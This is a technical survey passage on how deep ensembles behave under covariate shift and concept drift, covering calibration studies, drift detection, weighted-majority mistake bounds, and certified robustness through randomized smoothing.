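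Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on ordinary digits, but when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted, its Brier score was much better than the others'. It was less confident overall and much less often confidently wrong. Ovadia and colleagues could not recommend it generally, because it was hard to get working on ImageNet and on text models. They also note that the methods ranked differently on MNIST than on the other datasets.

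In the advertising test, models predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement, using 37 million records from the company Criteo. To create a shift, the researchers gave each categorical feature a fixed probability of being replaced by a random value. The ensemble separated clicks from non-clicks best at most levels of shift. It also usually had the best Brier score, but dropout's was better once the probability of replacement exceeded 60%.

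Despite its better Brier score, the ensemble had a median ECE of 10.0% on this task, no better than the single network's 9.7%, while dropout had 8.5%. Temperature scaling raised the single network's median ECE to 11.3%. Random replacement isn't pure covariate shift, because the replaced values carry no information about the user, so the probability of a click given the recorded features changes too.

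### Flagging new classes

Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. They used posts on the other ten topics as shifted data and sentences from an unrelated collection as completely unfamiliar data. The network had no correct class for either, so this tested whether it would become less certain. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics. Applying dropout or variational inference to only the last layer gave more confident errors than the uncorrected network.

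They also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and mixed in sequences from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

Zamyatin and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on an easier task, flagging photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the house numbers, a single network wrongly flagged 31.8% of the CIFAR-10 images and a deep ensemble 19.9%.

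### Effective robustness

A model can do better under shift simply because it is a better model. To separate this effect from genuine robustness, Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the idea of effective robustness in 2020. They observed that a network's accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts its accuracy on a shifted dataset very closely. Let $\beta(A)$ be the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy $A$. Then

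$$\text{effective robustness}=A_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Suppose single networks with 90% ordinary accuracy typically reach 70% on shifted data, and those with 92% reach 74%. Combining several networks of the first kind into an ensemble might raise ordinary accuracy to 92% and accuracy on shifted data to 74%. The ensemble is then four points better than its members on shifted data, but its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with 92% ordinary accuracy would typically do as well.

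Abe and colleagues applied this test to ensembles in 2022. They used 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models that other researchers had trained, and added networks of their own. Most of the ensembles had four members. Some combined networks of one architecture, while others mixed architectures of similar accuracy.

The ensembles lay on the same trend as the single networks. For ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, error on the original test set explained more than 99% of the variation in error on the new one, both among single networks and among ensembles. For CIFAR-10 models tested on CINIC-10, which takes images of the same ten classes from ImageNet, it explained 88% among single networks and 85% among ensembles. Log loss and the Brier score showed the same pattern. Mixing architectures did not lift ensembles above the trend, and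 neither did using dropout or BatchEnsemble in place of separate networks.

The evidence on calibration is weaker. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had a somewhat lower ECE than single networks with similar ordinary ECE. However, ordinary ECE predicted shifted ECE poorly among single networks, so there was no clear trend to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues therefore relied on a related measure based on squared calibration gaps. This measure gave a usable trend for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the models split into two groups by architecture, and ordinary calibration explained only about 11% of the variation overall.

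The published fit statistics for CIFAR-10.1 match those for CINIC-10 in every digit, probably because of a copying error. The claim about CIFAR-10.1 therefore depends on the plotted results.

### Two different controls for size

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do well under shift only because they have more parameters. They doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, with and without dropout, and found that the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. They concluded that size alone does not explain the ensemble's good calibration. Abe and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger single network can match an ensemble.

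The two studies controlled for different things. Doubling the filters tests the effect of one particular increase in a single network's size. It roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the larger network still had less than half as many as the ten-member ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues also did not choose the larger network to match the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary images.

Effective robustness instead compares models with equal performance on ordinary data, whatever their size. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of 18-layer networks with a much larger single network that matched its Brier score and had nearly the same accuracy.

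| | Ordinary accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Shifted accuracy (CIFAR-10.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four 18-layer networks | 94.26% | 86.10% |
| One 18-layer network, four times as wide | 94.28% | 86.26% |

Both findings can be true. A moderately larger network may fail to match an ensemble under shift, while a network that matches the ensemble on ordinary data also matches it on shifted data.

Some disagreement may remain about severe corruption, because Abe and colleagues' clearest trends come from natural photographs. Under the strongest artificial corruptions, single networks strayed further from the trend, so their ordinary accuracy was a less reliable guide to their performance. The ensembles still overlapped heavily with the single networks, but overlap between two scattered groups is weaker evidence than two groups on the same line. The 2019 comparison also focused mostly on calibration,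 for which the effective-robustness test is least conclusive.

### Natural shifts and fine-tuned foundation models

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained from scratch and images with artificial corruptions. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and fine-tune it for their own task. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, July 2025) compared the two approaches on eight tasks with natural shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different stains, and wildlife photographs from different places. Four of the eight shifts also changed how common the classes were, which usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ as well, so those four were not pure covariate shifts.

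The researchers trained 420 models. Classifiers fine-tuned from models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, whichever calibration method the researchers applied after training. In a further test, they attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than to the models' greater size. One possible reason is that the pretraining data contained images similar to the shifted ones, which would make the shift smaller for these models than it looks.

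Ensembling improved calibration further in both groups, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. Each ensemble combined three classifiers drawn at random from those already trained, so its members could differ in architecture as well as random seed. The study supports combining separately trained models but does not isolate the effect of the deep-ensemble method.

On shifted data, scaling each member's temperature before averaging gave a lower ECE than scaling the average afterwards. On unshifted data, scaling afterwards gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks, in line with Rahaman and Thiery's advice to average first.

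Wu and Gales's argument offers a likely explanation. Suppose an ensemble is right on 85% of ordinary inputs. Calibrating its members before averaging might give an average confidence of 80%, five points too low, while calibrating the average itself gives 85%. Suppose a shift then cuts accuracy to 70% and lowers confidence by five points in both cases. The first ensemble is now overconfident by five points and the second by ten, because the first ensemble's initial underconfidence offsets some of the overconfidence that shift tends to cause.

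Other methods that improved calibration under shift also often worsened it on ordinary data. Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to calibrate single classifiers. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks but sometimes made it much worse on ordinary data. For ensembles, adding the pictures often worsened calibration on both shifted and ordinary data. Training with label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions improved calibration under shift for both single models and ensembles, but often worsened it on ordinary data. Developers choosing among these methods therefore have to decide how much shift to expect.

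### Satellite images under cloud

An August 2026 study by Lehmann and colleagues is less encouraging. They tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on general photographs, and one used random features. For each of four classification datasets, the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of the encoders, leaving the encoders' weights unchanged. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

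The table gives the results for cloud. The last column shows the effect of using an ensemble of five linear classifiers, averaged over the 15 encoders for which the study reports ensemble results.

| Cloud severity | Average accuracy | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders | Change in ECE from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% | – |
| Level 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% | −2.4 points |
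| Level 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | −3.4 points |

Ensembling removed only about 7% of the average calibration error at either level. It lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 encoders at level 3 but for only 9 at level 5. The largest improvement at level 5 was 18 points, for the encoder OLMo-Base, and the largest increase was almost three points. Temperature scaling did even less, changing the average ECE of the satellite encoders at level 3 from 40.0% to 40.3%.

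These figures are weak evidence about full deep ensembles, because all five members used the same encoder. If cloud distorts the encoder's features, every member receives the same distorted features and can make the same mistake. Training a linear classifier on log loss with a penalty on large weights is also a convex problem with a single best solution, so different random seeds should lead to nearly the same classifier if training runs long enough. The weak results of last-layer methods in the 2019 benchmark are consistent with this. Five separately trained encoders might do better, but Lehmann and colleagues did not test this.

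Lehmann and colleagues found that satellite encoders and general encoders were equally well calibrated on clear images, but the satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every level of all three corruptions. This does not necessarily contradict the favourable results for foundation models, because pretraining can improve calibration under shift even if some kinds help less than others. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their foundation models and compared them with networks trained from scratch, whereas Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and compared two kinds of pretraining. The two groups of encoders also differed in architecture and size.

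Calibration on clear images barely predicted calibration under cloud. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.07 at level 3, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. A developer who expects cloudy images therefore has to measure calibration on them.

Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. Withholding the 10% of predictions each classifier was least confident about improved accuracy, but the gain shrank towards zero as the corruptions grew more severe, because many of the remaining errors were made with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of shift in the encoder's internal features instead of the classifier's confidence, but they have not yet shown that this improves calibration.

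## Concept drift: when the correct answer changes

When the correct answers change, an ensemble that nobody updates keeps giving the old ones, and its confidence and the disagreement among its members may not reveal the problem. To keep it accurate, developers need recent labels, which they can use to reweight, replace or retrain the members. Most tests of these methods use decision trees, and few test deep ensembles directly.

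### What counts as concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and answer. Suppose a bank's model predicts which borrowers will repay. If interest rates rise, applicants with the same income and debts as before may default more often, so the correct predictions can change even though the applications look the same.

Many authors use the term more widely. *Diverse Instances-Weighting Ensemble based on Region Drift Disagreement for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Liu, Lu and Zhang, 2020) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers as concept drift. It calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in $P(y\mid x)$ "actual drift". Under this wider definition, a method can count as a remedy for concept drift even if it was tested only on changes in the inputs.

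Drift can take several forms:

- Sudden drift happens at one moment, for example when a new tax rule takes effect on 1 January.
- Gradual drift mixes the old and new rules for a while, with the new one becoming more common. Some authors separate out incremental drift, in which the rule itself moves in small steps.
- Recurring drift brings an old rule back, as when customers' habits change every December and then return to normal. It gives developers a reason to keep old models.

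### Why a fixed ensemble cannot detect the change

Training turns the members into fixed functions $f_1,\dots,f_M$. Confidence, entropy and mutual information all depend only on the members' predictions, so each of them is some function $g(x)$ of the input. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the drift, then for any set of values $A$

$$P_{\text{after}}\bigl(g(x)\in A\bigr)=P_{\text{before}}\bigl(g(x)\in A\bigr)$$

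This equation does not include the correct answer $y$, so the ensemble's confidence and the disagreement among its members do not change when $y$ changes.

The same holds for any test on a series of independent inputs and the predictions for them. An alarm that goes off by mistake 1% of the time before the drift will go off 1% of the time after it. Adding members or changing the architecture would not help.

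The inputs often change along with the rule, and a monitor may detect the change in inputs. But this doesn't show whether the correct answers have changed too, so the monitor may raise the same alarm for a harmless covariate shift.

### Two drifts that look the same

Suppose an ensemble answers yes/no questions, always with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. Then 30% of the labels flip at random. The ensemble is now right when its old answer was right and the label did not flip, or when its old answer was wrong and the label did flip:

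$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.3=0.66$$

Its accuracy falls to 66%, but its confidence stays at 90%. The last column of the table shows a different drift, in which the correct answers reverse for an identifiable 30% of the inputs, such as all applicants from one region.

| | Before | Random flips | Reversal for 30% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the old ensemble | 90% | 66% | 66% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 90% | 90% |
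| ECE | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Best accuracy of a new model | 90% | 66% | 90% |

The two drifts look the same in the first four rows, but they need different remedies. Random flips make the task harder for every model, so the best remedy is to lower the confidence to 66%, here with a temperature of 3.3. After the reversal, a model trained on new labels could get back to 90% accuracy.

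Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two cases by dividing an old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on data from the period in question. The ratio is $66/66=1$ for the random flips and $66/90=0.73$ for the reversal. A fall in accuracy over time therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is out of date.

### Does averaging alleviate drift?

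Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepBooTS*, argue that ensembling alleviates concept drift in forecasting because it reduces variance without raising bias. The premise is correct, but it does not support the conclusion if the rule changes. Let $f_0$ be the old rule and $f_t$ the new one. Leaving out noise in the answers, the expected squared error at an input is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f-f_t)^2\right]=\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)+\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-f_t\right)^2$$

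A model that learned the old rule without bias has $\mathbb{E}[\hat f]=f_0$, so the last term is $(f_0-f_t)^2$, the squared distance between the rules. Suppose the old answer was 10 and the new one is 14, and each member's prediction has a variance of 4. One member has an expected error of $4+16=20$. Averaging five independent members gives $0.8+16=16.8$, and infinitely many give 16. The ensemble still has a lower error than one member, but averaging removes none of the error that the drift caused.

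DeepBooTS includes a theorem that an ensemble has a lower error than a single model after the distribution changes. The proof assumes that the true function stays the same, and its main step is headed "covariate shift", so the theorem does not cover a change in $P(y\mid x)$.

The "members" of DeepBooTS are blocks of one network that train together and correct one another's errors, so it is also not a deep ensemble. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence between blocks makes their variance result an ideal bound.

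The DeepBooTS paper reports an average improvement of 15.8% over existing forecasting methods. That figure appears to compare a version of DeepBooTS that reads 336 past values with iTransformer. The version that reads 96 values has a squared error only about 4.8% lower than iTransformer's, averaged over the six groups of datasets. DeepBooTS may well be a good forecaster, but these experiments do not measure how well it forecasts after the rule changes.

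### Drift detectors and late labels

When labels are available, a drift detector can track a model's error rate and raise an alarm when the rate rises by more than chance would explain. One widely used detector, ADWIN, compares the older and newer parts of a window of recent results and discards the older part if the two differ too much.

A simpler detector could count the errors in the last 100 labeled predictions of the ensemble in the example. Before the drift, it should find about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so it could raise an alarm when the count exceeds 19, which is three standard deviations above the expected count. After the drift, each new label replaces an old one and adds 0.24 errors on average, so the count passes 19 after about 38 new labels.

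Those 38 labels may take a long time to arrive. A bank may not learn for months that a borrower has stopped paying, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If the ensemble makes 1,000 predictions a day and labels arrive after 30 days, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 66% causes 7,200 extra errors before the first label from after the drift arrives. If the rule changes again within those 30 days, the ensemble will be updated for a rule that no longer applies.

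People can shorten this delay by checking a small random sample of predictions straight away. A sample of 38 labels is too small to train a new network, but it is affordable in many applications.

The standard test procedure, test-then-train, uses each example first to test the model and then to train it, as Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*. This treats every label as available immediately, so the results are probably too favourable for systems whose labels arrive late.

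### Reweighting and replacing members

A single model that adapts to drift has to forget old data at some rate. Abassi (2019) notes in *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* that a long training window contains outdated examples, while a short one may hold too few to learn from. An ensemble can avoid choosing one window by keeping models from different periods and weighting them by their current performance.

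Haixun Wang and colleagues proposed such a method in 2003. It trains a new classifier on each batch of data and then tests all the classifiers on the latest batch. Each member's weight is

$$w_m=\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{random}}-\mathrm{MSE}_m$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_m$ is the average of $(1-p_m(y\mid x))^2$ over that batch and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{random}}$ is the score of a classifier that guesses from the class frequencies. With two equally common classes, guessing scores 0.25. A member that scores 0.09 gets a weight of 0.16 and one that scores 0.20 gets 0.05. A member at 0.40 is worse than guessing, so the method drops it.

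Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, adjust the weights of members that learn continuously from new examples. In scikit-multiflow, a software library for data streams, the default settings update the weights at every fiftieth example, in four steps:

1. Halve the weight of each member that got the example wrong.
2. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1.
3. Remove any member whose weight is below 0.01.
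4. If the weighted vote was wrong, add a new member with a weight of 1.

Suppose five members vote on a question whose correct answer is "no".

| Member | Weight before | Vote | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | no | 1 |
| E | 0.016 | yes | removed (0.008) |
| F | – | – | 1 (new) |

"Yes" wins the vote by 2.52 to 1, so the ensemble is wrong and a new member, F, is added. On the next similar question, A, B and C would still outvote D by 1.25 to 1, unless F had already learned enough to vote with D.

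Kolter and Maloof tested the method on 30 datasets. They concluded that it did better than single models that keep learning from new examples and better than ensembles with a fixed number of equally weighted members.

Two later methods treat an ensemble's old members differently. Learn++.NSE trains a new member on every batch and keeps the old ones, with weights that depend mostly on their recent errors. If an old rule returns, the members that learned it regain their influence. Adaptive Random Forest gives each of its decision trees a separate drift detector. When a detector gives an early warning, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and it swaps that tree in if the detector confirms the drift.

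Liu and colleagues call methods with an explicit drift detector "active" and those that adapt continuously "passive". An active method can respond strongly to a sudden drift, but it performs worse if the detector misses a drift or raises a false alarm. A passive method avoids that risk by adapting whether or not anything has changed.

Reweighting alone would do little for an ordinary deep ensemble. Its members train on the same data, so after a drift they all apply the outdated rule, and no weighting of their predictions can produce the new one. A developer would need to add members trained on more recent data.

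### How many mistakes a weighted vote can make

For yes/no questions, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of data. It applies to their weighted majority algorithm, published in full in 1994. In its simplest form, $N$ members start with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves a member's weight each time that member makes a mistake.

When the vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part reduces the total to at most three quarters of its previous value. After $m$ wrong votes, the total is therefore at most $N(3/4)^m$. If the best member has made $m_*$ mistakes, its own weight is $(1/2)^{m_*}$, which cannot exceed the total:

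$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{m_*}\le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^m\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\le\frac{m_*+\log_2N}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx2.41\,(m_*+\log_2N)$$

If an ensemble has ten members and the best one makes 20 mistakes, the vote makes at most 56. The proof requires no assumptions about how the questions arise, so this bound holds under every kind of drift.

But the guarantee is weak when no single member does well over the whole period. Suppose member A is always right for 500 questions and always wrong for the next 500, while B does the opposite. Each makes 500 mistakes, so the bound exceeds the number of questions. The algorithm does fail here, because B's weight has fallen to $2^{-500}$ by the time of the drift, and A has to make about 500 mistakes before B catches up.

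Fixed-share methods, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, solve this by keeping every weight from getting too small. After each question, the algorithm takes a small share $\alpha$ of each member's weight and divides it equally among the other members. With $\alpha=0.01$, B still has about 2% of the total weight when the drift occurs, and it outweighs A after A votes wrong six times.

The same proof now allows a comparison with a sequence of members instead of one. Consider the best sequence that switches members $k$ times in $T$ questions, and let $m_k$ be its number of mistakes. The sharing step keeps the total weight constant, so each wrong vote still cuts it by at least a quarter. Counting how much weight flows along the sequence gives

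$$m\le2.41\left(m_k+\log_2N+k\log_2\frac{N-1}{\alpha}+(T-1-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

In the example, switching from A to B at the right moment gives no mistakes, so $m_k=0$ and $k=1$. The bound is 53 mistakes in 1,000 questions. The third term is the amount each switch adds to the bound, and the last is the amount added by sharing weight when nothing has changed. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the amount added per switch but increases the amount added in stable periods.

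Both bounds are useful only if some member predicts well after the drift. In *Using additive expert ensembles to cope with concept drift*, Kolter and Maloof address this by adding new members over time. They proved bounds relative to a model trained on any one stretch of the data, such as one that starts training on the day of the drift.

### Disagreement before and after a drift

In *The Impact of Diversity on On-line Ensemble Learning* (2010), Minku, White and Yao studied how disagreement among members affects an ensemble that keeps learning. They varied the disagreement through online bagging, in which each member trains on each new example a random number of times, possibly zero. If that number averages 1, a member skips about 37% of the examples, as in ordinary bagging. If it averages 0.1, a member skips about 90%, and the members have much less training in common.

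According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, ensembles whose members disagreed less had lower test errors before a drift, but those with high disagreement could do better after it. More disagreement reduced the initial rise in error but did not speed up long-term recovery. One plausible reason is that members with little training in common have also fitted the old rule less closely, so they have less to unlearn.

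A natural response is to keep both kinds of ensemble. In *DDD*, Minku and Yao maintain ensembles with different levels of disagreement and report better accuracy than other approaches. Liu and colleagues instead give the members different drift tests and take votes from those that disagree most about where the data have changed.

In the 2010 experiments, the ensemble members kept training on new labels, and the amount of disagreement among them affected how they started to adapt. We therefore can't conclude that disagreement protects a deep ensemble that has stopped learning.

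### Tests on data streams with decision trees

Abadifard, Gheibuni and colleagues (2023), in *DynED*, compared six methods on 15 data streams, four real and 11 artificial. Their own method, DynED, keeps a pool of up to 500 decision trees and uses ten at a time to vote. When accuracy falls, it gives more weight to disagreement among the trees when choosing those ten.

| Method | Average accuracy |
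|---|---|
| DynED | 89.6% |
| Streaming Random Patches (trees) | 88.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging (trees) | 87.6% |
| SAM-kNN (one nearest-neighbour model) | 87.3% |
| Adaptive Random Forest (trees) | 84.7% |
| Kappa Updated Ensemble (trees) | 78.8% |

SAM-kNN, the closest method here to a single-model baseline, classifies an example by the most similar ones in its memory. On average, it beat two of the five ensembles. Its lead over Adaptive Random Forest comes almost entirely from one artificial stream of moving squares, where SAM-kNN scored 97% and Adaptive Random Forest scored 57%. Without that stream, both average about 87%.

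DynED had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 15 streams, but only its advantage over the Kappa Updated Ensemble was statistically significant. Abadifard and colleagues tuned DynED's settings but ran the other methods with their defaults, which may explain some of its small lead.

The comparison has no baseline that simply retrains one model on recent data at regular intervals, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from combining models and how much comes from using new labels at all. Cabrera Martin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and conclude that adaptive ensembles and methods that learn how to adapt consistently do better than static models, but they also note a lack of standard benchmarks for comparing methods across fields. Static models are also a weak baseline after a drift.

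### Neural networks on time-ordered data

Holzinger and Colletti's *Drift Happens* (July 2026) is the broadest recent comparison for neural networks, though it tests no ensembles. They trained networks on all data up to a given date and tested them on later periods, using 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, online product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025.

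The portrait task was to classify each student as male or female. The table shows results for four of the 21 models, averaged over all training cutoffs. "Frozen" models are pretrained encoders with a new linear classifier on top. Decay is the loss of accuracy between the last training year and later years.

| Model | Accuracy, last training year | Accuracy, later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
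| Large convolutional network | about 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | about 80% | 70.6% | 9.2 points |
| Small fully connected network | about 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| DINOv3-S (frozen) | about 66% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust afterwards. This is true if robustness means how little a model's score drops, but it could mislead someone choosing a model. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the small fully connected one, yet it was still far more accurate in later years and had the highest later accuracy of all 21 models.

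The product reviews gave a similar result overall. The steadiest model, a frozen DeBERTa-v3 encoder, had a squared error of 0.849 on later reviews, compared with 0.776 for a small transformer whose error had grown twice as much. The order sometimes reversed. When training stopped in the first half of 2014, three recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had larger errors on later reviews than three simpler networks that ignored word order. On the scientific abstracts, most models lost about three points and differed little.

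Time alone does not explain the losses. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1978 were on average 5.3 points more accurate on later years than on 1978, so the portraits from that year were probably harder to classify. The study also does not isolate concept drift, because clothes, hairstyles and image quality changed along with any change in $P(y\mid x)$.

Iovine and colleagues' ratio corrects for such differences in difficulty. They applied it to satellite images of buildings and land, using a network they fine-tuned year by year. For an average of 5.1 years after training stopped, the network was at least 60% as accurate as one trained on the year being tested. They looked only six years ahead, so the true average could be longer. But 60% is a lenient standard. If a new network were right 80% of the time, an old one would need to be right only 48% of the time.

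Holzinger and Colletti trained every portrait model with five random seeds, which is how a deep ensemble is built, but they averaged the five accuracy scores instead of the predictions. Averaging the predictions would show whether an ensemble loses accuracy more slowly than its members or just starts from a higher level.

Deep ensembles have rarely been tested directly on time-ordered data. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (2025) notes that only a few studies have examined uncertainty estimates under shifts over time. It compares deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and post-hoc calibration on drug-discovery data, tracking how both the molecules and the results change over the history of individual laboratory tests. This is closer to real use than testing on artificially corrupted data.

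The two time series in Blørstad and colleagues' comparison of BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles are another example, because the test data came after the training data. But two series and very small networks provide little evidence, and a chronological split does not show whether the inputs or the rule changed. Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles did well on corrupted images, but the correct labels stayed the same, so this result does not show how the ensembles handle concept drift.

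Some neural forecasting methods update an ensemble as new data arrive. OneNet, from 2023, combines a network that models each series over time with one that models relations between series, and keeps adjusting the weight given to each. A useful test for deep ensembles would compare an ensemble updated this way with a single network retrained on the same recent labels, using the same total compute and realistic delays before the labels arrive.

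## Certified robustness: guarantees for the worst case

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction for an input stays the same under every change in a stated set, such as all changes to an image that are smaller than a given size. It does not prove that the prediction is correct. The benefits of ensembles described so far are averages over many inputs, so they do not rule out a harmful change to a particular input. Combining networks can strengthen certificates, but only when used with a method that produces proofs.

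### What a certificate proves

For images, the stated set usually contains every change $\delta$ whose length, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, is below a radius $r$. A classifier $F$ has a certified radius of $r$ at input $x$ if there is a proof that

$$F(x+\delta)=F(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_2<r$$

A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. If each runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 0.009 to every number, about two of the 255 steps of brightness, or a change of just under 0.5 to a single number. Moving the photograph sideways by a few pixels usually falls far outside the radius, although a person would hardly notice.

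*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the certified radius from the true one, the distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For a correct prediction, the certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a proof covers distances up to 0.5 and an attack changes the prediction at 0.8, the true radius is between 0.5 and 0.8. A failed attack does not establish a bound, because a better one might succeed.

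Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as a chosen value.

### Why accuracy and calibration are not enough

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and have an unlimited certified radius, yet still be useless. Suppose it always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% and breaks ties in favour of "cat". It labels every image a cat, so no change to an image can alter its prediction and its certified radius is unlimited. It is perfectly calibrated because it is right 10% of the time.

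An ensemble can also be accurate and well calibrated but have little certified robustness. Suppose every cat in a dataset was photographed with a camera that sets one corner pixel to 0.51, and every dog with a camera that sets it to 0.49. All the members of an ensemble learn to classify images using only that pixel. On photographs from these cameras, the ensemble is always right and always certain, so its accuracy and calibration are perfect and its members never disagree. But lowering the pixel by slightly more than 0.01 changes the prediction from cat to dog, so no valid certificate can have a radius much above 0.01.

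A certificate also does not protect against changes in the correct answer, because it proves only that the prediction stays the same.

### Ensemble defences without proofs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Ensembles seemed a natural defence, because a change that fools one network might not fool the others. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) reviews several defences that made the members of an ensemble differ from one another. The developers of these defences tested them with existing attacks but did not provide certificates.

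Several ensemble defences lost much of their reported robustness when researchers tested them with stronger attacks. One reason is that an attacker can treat the ensemble as a single function and search for an input change that makes the combined prediction wrong. Members that make different mistakes on ordinary images may still share a weakness that such a search can find.

### Randomized smoothing

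The most widely used way to certify large networks is randomized smoothing. It turns any classifier $F$ into a new classifier $G$ that returns the class $F$ chooses most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\bigl(F(x+\varepsilon)=c\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the input. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the leading class under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that $G$ keeps its prediction for every change shorter than

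$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$, raising $p_A$ from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.64.

The proof for two classes considers every possible classifier that chooses class A with probability $p_A$ under the noise. Shifting the input by $\delta$ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The classifier that suffers most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its probability of choosing A falls to

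$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a shift of 0.3 can lower the probability of A to 0.75 at worst. A shift of 0.64 can lower it to one half, where A is no longer guaranteed to win. The argument makes no assumptions about the network, so it also holds when $F$ is an ensemble.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the standard procedure estimates it by sampling:

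1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate wins.
3. Calculate a lower bound for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound for $p_A$ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the maximum radius is about $2.5\sigma$.

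This procedure replaces $p_B$ with $1-p_A$, a simple upper bound that is loose when there are many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that estimating both probabilities can give a certificate even when $p_A$ is below one half. For example, with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.2$, estimating both gives a radius of 0.15, whereas the simpler procedure would abstain.

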